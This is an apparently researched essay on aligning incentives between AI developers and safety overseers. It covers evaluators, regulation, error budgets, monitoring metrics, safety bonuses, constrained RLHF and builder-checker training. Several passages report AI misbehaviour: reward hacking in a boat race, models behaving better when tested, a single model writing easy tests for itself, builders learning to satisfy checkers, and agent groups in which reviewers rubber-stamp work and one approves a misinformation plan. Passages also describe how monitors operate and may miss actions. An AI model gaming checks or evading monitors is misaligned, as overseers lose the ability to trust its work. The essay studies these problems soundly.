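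Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive about the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, even if it would probably refuse.

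Anthropic gives evaluators broader access than OpenAI does, but both companies choose their own evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. Anthropic still selects them, however, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its report.

The other weakness is secrecy about model architecture, the internal design of a model. Anthropic doesn't share it with METR because a leak would be so valuable to competitors. But the dispute at OpenAI was partly about whether new architectures would make models' reasoning harder to monitor, and an evaluator who can't see the design may not learn of such a problem until the company has trained the model. The most commercially sensitive information can also be the most important for safety, so there may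 be no access rule that fully satisfies both the company and its evaluators.

### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to regulating overseers' incentives directly. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of such a culture, including that incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and that the staff who assess and reduce risks are independent enough. Under the code, companies should also assign responsibility for managing, monitoring and independently checking risks, much like the three lines of defence.

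OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed. But "appropriate" incentives and "sufficient" independence are hard for a regulator to measure. A company could comply on paper by giving overseers a separate bonus scheme, while everyone's shares still rose in value with each launch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure and staff protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and describe how they use outside assessors, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and update anyone who makes a report on what happens next.

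SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to address the problem. It doesn't extend in the same way to reports made to a private evaluator such as METR. An employee who told METR about a danger could therefore be less protected from retaliation than one who told the government, even if METR was more likely to understand the danger.

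If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI. But the researchers' public accounts mostly describe proposals and conversations with outsiders, and it isn't clear that any of these would count as a protected report.

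California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in November that the company had 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" and that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which no embedded evaluator at OpenAI can demand.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. OpenAI says its four evaluators are part of how it meets this commitment, which is plausible because the commitment is much looser than a promise of employee-like access.

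Illinois's SB 315 addresses audits. The Gujarat experiment suggests what to look for in any audit law: who chooses the auditor, where the fee comes from, whether anyone repeats the work, and who acts on a bad report. Gujarat had required audits for more than a decade before the experiment, but the requirement had done little to stop auditors from inventing their readings.

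## Can a shared metric make both teams want the same thing?

Independence protects overseers when they disagree with developers, but it doesn't give the two groups any more reason to agree. Google tried to resolve the conflict between its reliability engineers and product developers by making both teams depend on one number, the error budget.

### How an error budget works

Product managers set a reliability target, for example that a service should work 99.9 per cent of the time. Over thirty days, this allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers can release new versions until those minutes have been used up. Releases then stop and the team works on reliability.

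Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks. Its target is 99.9 per cent, so 1,000 of them can fail. If more fail, the team halts everything except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults. The halt applies even if another team caused the failures, though in that case developers may keep writing features to release later.

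An example with invented numbers shows how this changes what developers want. Suppose a service has already failed for 30 minutes in the past 30 days, and a new feature has a 20 per cent chance of causing a 20-minute outage. The outage would bring the total to 50 minutes and stop releases for 12 days, until some of the earlier failures were more than 30 days old. A day of extra testing would cut the chance of an outage to 5 per cent. Developers would lose 2.4 days on average without the test and 1.6 days with it (0.6 to a possible halt and one to testing), so even those who care only about speed will ask for the test themselves.

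With the full 43.2 minutes left, the same outage wouldn't stop releases, and developers would probably skip the test. Reliability engineers have little reason to object, because they have agreed to accept that much failure. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum. If a service never fails, its developers have probably missed chances to add features, so the engineers who run it can't claim perfect reliability as a success.

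### What the budget depends on

An error budget works only if someone can count the failures. A large website fails a few requests every day, and Google's monitoring system counts them without relying on either team's opinion. Feedback also has to be quick enough for developers to connect a failure with the release that caused it. Finally, the reliability engineers need the authority to stop a launch. The rest of the scheme depends on this authority, though Google mentions it only in brackets.

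Even at Google, the rule has exceptions. Google Cloud (2018) notes that an outage that uses a whole month's budget in one day would halt releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable". It recommends at least slowing releases drastically. In another of its examples, an outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day budget and, together with background errors, pushes the service over its limit. Releases can continue if the engineers judge that this kind of fault is rare enough or that they have dealt with it adequately. Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what to do next.

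These exceptions are sensible for a website, where a month without releases may cost more than another short outage. But they reopen the old argument just when the budget is supposed to settle it. The head of an AI company could easily find a similar reason for an exception when a rival is about to launch.

A team that has trouble launching features can also loosen its reliability target. Google did something like this openly in 2006, when it gave YouTube a lower target than its business applications because YouTube was still changing quickly. To choose a target, Google compares the cost of better reliability with the added revenue. For a service that earns $1 million, an improvement from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent is worth $900, not counting the losses that outages cause users.

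### When both teams agree on the wrong threshold

In the earlier release example, a sound release earned the company $10 million and a faulty one cost it $90 million, so the company's release threshold was 0.10. The developers' threshold was 0.50 and the overseers' was 0.02.

Suppose the company replaces those rewards by giving each team 1 per cent of its profit or loss on each release. Each team now earns $100,000 from a sound release and loses $900,000 from a faulty one, so both have a threshold of 0.10. Any other percentage would give the same threshold, as long as the teams actually bear their share of the losses. The company could ensure this by subtracting losses from what the teams had earned on other releases.

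But the threshold depends on the accuracy of the company's accounts. If only $30 million of the $90 million is traced to the release, and the rest shows up as customers who leave a year later, both teams will release below 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

If a company makes ten releases that each have a 0.20 chance of a fault, on average eight are sound and two are faulty. The shared metric shows a profit of $20 million, but the company has lost $100 million. The teams have stopped arguing, so the executive may not notice that anything is wrong. With separate rewards, the overseers would at least have objected.

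A faulty release might also do $400 million of harm to people outside the company. If everyone's losses count, the right threshold is 10 / (10 + 490), or 0.02.

| Losses that the shared metric includes | Loss from a faulty release ($ million) | Both teams' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Only losses traced to the release | 30 | 0.25 |
| All the company's losses | 90 | 0.10 |
| The company's and outsiders' losses | 490 | 0.02 |

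Like equity, a shared metric based on the company's profits would move overseers away from their original threshold of 0.02, which is the best one for the public in this example.

The company could correct this by charging the teams' bonus pool for $490 million of losses after each faulty release. It would have to estimate harm that nobody had billed it for and turn down some profitable releases. Legal liability for the other $400 million would have the same effect without depending on the company's goodwill.

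### Sharing a reward among many people

A shared reward also gives each person a reason to leave the work to others. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) models a team that divides everything it produces among its members, when nobody can observe how hard each one works. It shows that no way of dividing the output will lead all members to work as hard as would be best for the team.

Suppose 50 employees share a result equally, and each can do a careful check that takes effort worth 1 point and adds 20 points to the result on average. The employee who does the check receives 0.4 of those 20 points, which is less than the effort is worth to them. If all 50 employees skip the check for this reason, they save 50 points of effort and lose an average of 1,000 points from the result.

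Holmström's solution is to penalize the whole group. Everyone loses their reward if the result falls short of what full effort would have produced, and the money goes to somebody outside the team, such as the owner. An employee who skips one check can then lose the entire reward. A halt to releases works in a similar way, because one careless change can delay everybody's launches. But luck weakens the incentive, because one person's care matters less if the team could miss its target despite everyone's best efforts or meet it despite a skipped check.

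A shared bonus can sometimes work even in a large group. In 1995, Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the airline ranked high enough nationally for punctuality. *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) compared airports staffed by Continental with airports where it used contractors, who didn't get the bonus. Punctuality improved more where the airline's own employees did the work. Knez and Simester think this was because employees worked in small groups and could see which colleagues were causing delays.

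Developers and overseers who work closely together could put similar pressure on each other, but a careless search for flaws is harder to notice than a late aircraft. A colleague who has searched half-heartedly for a rare flaw looks much like one who has searched well and found nothing.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures in AI companies are common enough for an ordinary error budget. A company could count how often its chatbot stops working or how often its agents take small actions without permission. Theft of model weights and help with a biological weapon are too rare for this. If a company decided to accept one theft of its weights per century, the budget would stay full until a theft used all of it at once.

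The company might instead estimate the failure rate from tests, but this takes many trials. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the company can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

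An AI company can run 30,000 automated trials, and if none fails, it can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a rate just below that may still be far too high. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If one in 10,000 had gone badly wrong, that would have been more than 100,000 failures in a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a billion, Anthropic would need three billion trials without a failure.

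The trials also have to resemble real use. A set of 300 situations, each repeated 100 times with slightly different wording, may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. Criminals will try things that testers haven't thought of, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Whole releases are even rarer. A company with ten major releases a year would need 30 years without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one release in 100 causes one. By then, its first models would be useless as evidence about its latest ones.

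### What companies can measure instead

A company can count near misses, or measure how well it watches its systems and repairs their faults. Anthropic published some measurements of this kind in September 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) names three of them. Roughly, coverage is how much agent activity the company monitors, latency is how quickly the monitor works, and escalation rate is how often the monitor passes a case on for further review.

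About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

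This is a lot of monitoring, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figures. But the figures don't show how many dangerous actions the monitor missed. If it blocked fewer decisions next year, the agents might be behaving better or the monitor might be getting worse. People see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so human oversight depends heavily on whether the automated review picks the right ones.

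The figure of 100 per cent also covers only one platform. OpenAI wasn't monitoring its models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, such monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. A company that monitored 99 per cent of its agents' actions would appear to have excellent coverage, even if the missing 1 per cent came from tests of hacking skill, which are some of its most dangerous work.

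All these measures become easier to distort once someone's bonus or launch depends on them.

| Measure | How a team could improve the figure without improving safety | A possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Report fewer of them, or class more as trivial | Reward staff for reports and repairs, whatever the total |
| Share of activity monitored | Leave unusual systems out of the total, or use a cheap monitor that notices little | Have someone outside the team list the systems, and report the riskiest ones separately |
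| Time to review | Close difficult cases without reading them properly | Have a second reviewer repeat a random sample |
| Overdue fixes | Set later deadlines, or downgrade serious faults | Let a separate team set deadlines and severity |

Near misses need particular care as a metric, because a low count can mean either that a company is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. American aviation has dealt with this by protecting people who report. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't fine people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, so they have less reason to fear reporting mistakes to it.

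An AI company can also copy part of Thurgood's policy without knowing any failure rate. The policy requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair after any single incident that uses more than 20 per cent of a four-week budget. The company could require the same after any near miss of a certain severity. Developers would then have a reason to prevent near misses, but also to dispute how severe each one was.

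A more promising idea is to give the monitor an error budget of its own. Each month, security staff could plant 400 harmless imitations of dangerous actions among the agents' real work, and the company could allow the monitor to miss 20 of them, or 5 per cent. After the twenty-first miss, agents would get no new permissions until the monitor improved. Staff could count the misses quickly, and nobody would get hurt. Developers who wanted more access for their agents would also want a better monitor. But the planted actions would cover only dangers that the security staff could imagine, and the staff would have to keep the examples secret from anyone who trained the monitor.

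### Who reads the meter?

Google's developers and reliability engineers can't easily dispute a count of failed requests. The limits that matter most to AI overseers are much more open to interpretation. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

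METR had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of other confidential data, but the public has much less evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain which was right.

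Outside evaluators can help with the simpler measures. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators track figures like the ones it published in September, and an evaluator with access to its systems could confirm that the monitor covered everything the company claimed. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges there are no standard methods for such measurements, so two companies could publish the same percentage and mean different things by it. An evaluator can check a count, but a count isn't enough for a release rule if informed people can't agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

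### Did paying for safety work elsewhere?

A safety bonus can go badly wrong, as it did at Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistics. Its executives received about two-thirds of their target safety bonus, and safety counted for a quarter of their annual bonus formula. After a public outcry, senior executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

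Transocean's formula used the rate of injuries and a measure of how severe incidents could have been, and neither reflected the size of the disaster. If a company's ordinary injuries fell from 200 to 150 in a year, an explosion could kill 11 people and the total would still be about 20 per cent lower. Helmets and handrails prevent many injuries but do little to prevent explosions. BP had made a related mistake before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that the company had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents.

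An AI company could make the same mistake by paying executives to reduce the number of minor incidents. Filters that catch rude answers might lower that number every year without making the company any better at stopping an agent from breaking out of its sandbox.

After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, Boeing changed the annual bonus formula in its commercial aircraft division. Safety and quality made up 60 per cent of the new formula, whereas financial results had made up 75 per cent of the old one. The change was large enough for employees to notice, and it applied to ordinary staff as well as executives. But the American regulator also limited production of the 737 MAX that January, and Boeing got a new chief executive in August, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the bonuses. If a division measures quality by counting defects, its staff can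 also improve the figure by looking less hard for them.

In 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from that July, cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' annual bonuses. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, had also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the previous year because of the company's security problems. The board cut it by about half, but his total pay still rose to $79.1 million.

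Figures for the following year suggest that the security incentive was small. Nadella earned about $96.5 million in the year to June 2025, including $84.2 million in shares and a $9.5 million cash bonus, according to the German article *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*. Only 30 per cent of his bonus formula depended on the board's assessment of his operational performance. If security made up a third of that part and scored as well as the rest, it earned him about $1.1 million, or a little over 1 per cent of his pay. The next year, his pay fell by $5.9 million to $90.6 million because of weaker Xbox revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). On these figures, he lost more pay because of Xbox than he would have lost for a complete failure on security.

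A small sum could still matter if it made executives discuss security with the board every year. The board also assesses the executives' work as a whole, which makes the incentive harder to game than Transocean's injury rate. But the directors have to be willing to give a low score to a chief executive whose company is doing well. For the year to June 2025, they scored Nadella's operational performance at about 152 per cent of target.

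Research on social and environmental targets in executive pay gives some grounds for optimism. *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) reports that large American companies that adopted such targets later reduced their emissions, produced more environmental inventions and rose in market value. The companies chose to adopt the targets, though, and some may already have been planning to change. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the chance of an AI disaster.

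Other studies are less encouraging. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) found that most large companies with these targets disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether executives had earned the money. *ESG Overperformance?* (Badawi and Bartlett, 2024) found that among S&P 500 companies that disclosed how their executives had done, only 2 per cent reported missing all their social and environmental targets, while 22 per cent missed all their financial ones. It seems more likely that many of the social and environmental targets were easy or the boards were generous than that the companies were unusually good at meeting them.

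A board could make safety matter more by cancelling the whole bonus after a serious lapse, instead of giving safety a small weight in the formula. Transocean reportedly did this for 2009, withholding executives' bonuses after four workers died. A year later, after 11 deaths and an enormous oil spill, it went back to its formula.

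## Can training objectives align AI systems that build with AI systems that check?

AI systems now do much of both the building and the checking. By Anthropic's own rating, its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Automated monitors did nearly all the checking on its most-used internal platform, where only about 50 flagged transcripts a week reached a person. Bonuses and budgets work on people, but a model has no salary or shares to lose. The closest equivalent for a model is its training objective, so a company that wants to balance capability and safety has to express that balance in numbers.

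### A reward as an incomplete contract

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what the model does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every situation, and would align the agent's interests perfectly with the principal's. People can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

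Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every situation, and thinking of more takes time and money. They also want some things they don't yet know how to turn into a score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Designers may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. They then have to judge how risky it is to release the system before they learn more, and developers and overseers are likely to disagree about that.

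Courts and customs fill many of the gaps in human contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way, by drawing on the norms people rely on. This seems a sensible aim, but a company would still have to train the model to do it, probably with another incomplete reward.

They discuss an obvious weakness in comparing a model to an employee, which is that an employee arrives with their own wishes, while a designer chooses what a model trains on. They reply that once the reward differs from what the designer really wants, the designer and the model are working towards different things, whatever the cause. This analogy explains why such gaps are normal, but a company can't use it to predict how much harm a particular gap will do.

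### Two goals in one score

Suppose a company is training an agent to do office work, and the agent could learn any of three behaviours. With behaviour A, it finishes nearly every job but often oversteps its permissions. With B, it stops to ask and gets less done. With C, it refuses most jobs. The company scores each behaviour for usefulness and safety, giving A (10, 2), B (5, 5) and C (2, 10).

The simplest way to combine the goals is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If usefulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

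| Weight on usefulness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 5 | 5.2 |

B beats A only if w is below 0.375 and beats C only if w is above 0.625, so no weight makes B the best. Developers and overseers might settle on a weight of 0.5, but this wouldn't give them a compromise in behaviour. A slightly higher weight would produce A, and a slightly lower one would produce C.

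An agent that did A half the time and C the other half would average 6 on both scores, which is better than B on each. So the company has a reason to want B only if a safety score of 2 is unacceptable whenever it occurs, for example because the agent might delete a customer's files. A weighted sum can't represent this requirement, because a very safe action in one case makes up for a dangerous one in another.

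The company could specify B with a constraint, by asking for the most useful behaviour that scores at least 5 for safety in every case. If it instead requires a score of 5 only on average, the agent can do A 62.5 per cent of the time and C the rest, which averages 7 for usefulness and 5 for safety. On average this is more useful than B and equally safe, but the agent would be overstepping its permissions in most of its work.

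### How training enforces a limit

Training moves a model towards higher scores, so the company has to turn its limit into part of the score. The usual method is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that acts as a price on breaking the limit. If we call it λ, the model's score in the example becomes

usefulness + λ × (safety − 5).

After each round of training, the company measures average safety. If it is below 5, λ goes up, and if it is above 5, λ goes down. A scores 10 − 3λ, B scores 5 and C scores 2 + 5λ. So A is best while λ is below 1, and C is best once λ is above 1. B never wins, because at any moment the model is still maximising a weighted sum. Each round of A pushes λ up by three steps and each round of C brings it down by five, so λ stays level only if A makes up five rounds in eight, or 62.5 per cent. (A real model shifts gradually instead of jumping between behaviours.)

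The final value of λ here is about 1, which means that lowering the limit from 5 to 4 would raise average usefulness by 1, from 7 to 8. Developers therefore get a precise figure for how much usefulness they lose to the safety limit, but overseers get no such figure for the harm it prevents.

To enforce the limit in every case, the company can penalise each shortfall and give no credit for extra safety. The score is then usefulness minus λ times the shortfall, so A gets 10 − 3λ, B gets 5 and C gets 2. B scores highest when λ is above about 1.67.

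*Safe RLHF* (2023) brought constraints of this kind to language models. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward. *Safe RLHF* asked people two separate questions: which answer was more helpful, and which was less harmful. Raters agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and about 67 per cent on safety, compared with about 62 per cent when they had to make a single judgement. People evidently find it hard to weigh both goals at once.

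The method then trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. It maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, and adjusts the multiplier during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the extra model takes memory and computing power. This safeguard therefore also uses resources that developers want.

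The limit on the average caused the problem we would expect from the A, B, C example. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) compared this limit with a penalty on each unsafe answer. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe with the limit, but only a few were with the penalty.

### Newer limits and what they miss

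Researchers have since tried to strengthen the limits. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applied constrained training, along with a separate defence system, to models that handle images as well as text. It reported improvements of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. A model that starts out poor at both can evidently improve at both, but these figures don't measure how hard the trade-off becomes for a model that is already good.

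A multiplier pushes a model towards its limit but doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the finished model will probably meet the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Both methods rely on a cost model to score harm. If the cost model gives harmful answers low scores, the guarantee can hold even though the finished model produces those answers.

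Rare disasters are another difficulty, because they hardly change an average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) in effect ranks a new model's answers and an older reference model's answers from least to most harmful, then compares the two lists at every rank. The paper reports that this method made models less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on harmful requests unlike those in training, while keeping them about as helpful.

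Chittepu and colleagues want a new model to be no more harmful than the old one at any rank when each model's answers are ordered by harm. But their training formula adds up the improvements and leaves out the ranks where the new model is worse, and they acknowledge that a good total doesn't guarantee that the new model meets this standard. Suppose the old model gives 99 answers with a harm of 2 and one with a harm of 10, while the new model gives 99 answers with no harm and one with a harm of 50. The formula shows a large improvement, and average harm falls from 2.08 to 0.5, although the worst answer is now five times as harmful. They also offer a version that lets a company give extra weight to the worst answers, which would help in this case. Overseers would probably want to put nearly all the weight on those answers, but developers might not.

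A model can also break its limit many times before training ends. In the example, if λ starts at zero, the agent does A for the first few rounds. Such violations mattered less when a model in training could only write text, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet from environments the company used for training and testing. To prevent such violations, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model run during training to stay within the limits. This requires estimating how close the model is to each limit from people's noisy yes-or-no judgements about safety.

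*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is producing an answer, without changing the trained model. A company could then tighten a limit after an incident without retraining. It could presumably loosen the limit just as easily before a launch, so overseers would need some control over the setting.

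### How should a company reward the checker?

A cost model is a simple checker model. Other checkers write tests or inspect another model's work, and a company has to decide what to reward them for. It has three main options.

| Rewards | When the checker earns its reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | When it exposes a fault in the builder's work | It may report false or trivial faults |
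| Shared | When the builder's work succeeds | Both models gain from an easy test |
| Separate | When its verdict matches an independent answer | Somebody has to supply that answer |

Suppose a builder model has written a faulty program. The checker can write an easy test, which the program will pass, or a hard one, which has a one-in-five chance of being invalid but will otherwise expose the fault. Neither model earns anything from an invalid test. If the test is valid, the builder earns 1 point if the program passes, and the checker earns 1 point if the test exposes a fault. A checker with its own reward earns an average of 0.8 points from the hard test and nothing from the easy one, so it learns to write hard tests. But if one model does both jobs and collects both rewards, it earns 1 point from the easy test and an average of only 0.8 from the hard one, so it learns to write easy tests.

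A reward shared by the builder and the checker is more effective if it depends on whether the program works for customers, because the checker then gains by catching a fault in time for the builder to fix it. But the company has to wait for that result, and a rare fault may never show up in it. Shared bonuses for human workers have the same weakness.

Using two models can also help for a more general reason. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) prove that copies of one model with different rewards can sometimes produce a combined result that no single reward would get from one copy, but that some ways of combining answers add nothing. They illustrate the theory with real models that compile lists of references, where a designer can give each copy a different topic and then merge the lists or keep only the references they share.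 The proofs assume that each copy maximises the reward it receives. They concern which results are possible and do not address whether one copy would check another well.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained two models with different rewards in what they called prover-verifier games. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a weaker one, the verifier, judged them. The verifier earned rewards when its judgments matched the known answers. The prover was sometimes rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions and sometimes for convincing it with wrong ones. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time also became better at checking the prover's solutions. The prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer.

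### Training coders and testers together

Programming suits such experiments because a computer can run the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a single model to write both programs and tests. It found that the obvious approach of rewarding a test when correct programs pass it leads to trivial tests. It therefore also rewarded tests for distinguishing correct programs from incorrect ones, using a set of reliable tests to determine which programs were correct.

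*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two models with opposed rewards. The coder got a higher reward when its programs passed tests, and the tester got a higher reward when they failed. The tester could read the program before writing its tests, which would make it easier for a single model doing both jobs to write tests that its program was sure to pass. Half of the tester's reward depended on whether its tests were valid. When the whole reward depended on validity, the tester wrote trivial tests, and when none of it did, training became unstable. *Code-A1* also reran tests that the coder's earlier programs had failed, to keep old faults from returning.

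The results are positive but modest. This table gives average scores on three programming benchmarks for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and the largest (7 billion).

| Training method | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.21 | 68.35 |
| Tests written by people | 56.23 | 70.37 |
| One model in both roles | 55.88 | 70.39 |
| Two models with opposed rewards | 56.95 | 70.72 |

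Opposed rewards did best at both model sizes, but for the larger model they were only 0.33 points ahead of a single model in both roles. That single model had to write its tests without seeing the program, so that it couldn't make them easy for its own program to pass. When each tester wrote five tests, the larger one trained with opposed rewards scored lower than the single model for catching deliberately planted faults (53.14 against 55.57). It still scored slightly higher overall because it made fewer mistakes about what a correct program should do.

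Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for giving checkers access to the builder's work. When they hid the program from the tester, the smallest coder's average score fell from 56.95 to 55.00, a bigger difference than the one between opposed rewards and a single model. Such access may therefore matter at least as much to a checker as a reward of its own. Human overseers can make a similar case for seeing how a model was built.

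All these experiments had a source of right answers. Wang and colleagues ran every test against a program they knew to be correct, so they could throw out invalid tests and correct wrong predictions. Nobody has an equivalent for questions like whether a frontier model would deceive its makers. Without one, a tester whose reward opposes the builder's could earn points by raising false alarms. The two models also began as copies of the same model, so they may share blind spots that no reward for finding faults would remove.

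### Do teams of AI agents check each other?

A company can also divide roles among agents without training them for it, by telling one to manage, one to build and another to review. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested such groups on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy projects based on real enforcement cases, such as increasing profits at a bank modeled on one that had discriminated against borrowers. The other two were software projects, including a news recommender project in which false stories attracted more views.

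Groups of agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals than a single agent running the same model, but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. People rated the ethics of 74 of the consultancy proposals without knowing their source. Proposals from groups averaged 0.38 out of 1, and those from single agents averaged 0.72. Single agents refused more jobs, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference.

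The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent split the project into narrow tasks, such as financial projections, and the agents assigned to them tended not to consider ethics. When an agent with a broader role did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the software projects, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking much further. One agent that had written a fairly balanced algorithm approved a colleague's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

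Shen and colleagues also varied the agents' incentives by telling some of them to ignore ethics. Among 90 consultancy groups, the best combinations of business and ethics scores all came from groups whose agents shared the same instructions, either ordinary ones or ones to ignore ethics. Adding a few agents who ignored ethics to an ordinary group made its proposals less ethical without a matching gain for the business. Conflict between roles therefore helped little here, perhaps because the agents who objected had no power to stop anything.

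The results vary greatly by model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between groups and single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy projects and nearly disappeared in a software project on treating sepsis. The gap stayed at 0.14 in the news project, although groups and single agents both behaved better than before. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails correctly. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, so today's agents may behave differently.

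The experiment still shows that a company can't count on an agent to check well just because it is labeled a reviewer. The reviewing agents had the same underlying model and the same overall goal as the builders, and no separate reward for finding problems. Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of extra review didn't close the gap. But they didn't train any agent to check well, so their results aren't evidence against such training.

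### When the builder learns to satisfy the checker

The main objection to training a builder on a checker's verdicts is that the builder may learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing what the company wants. The verdicts then lose their value as evidence, even if the checker hasn't changed.

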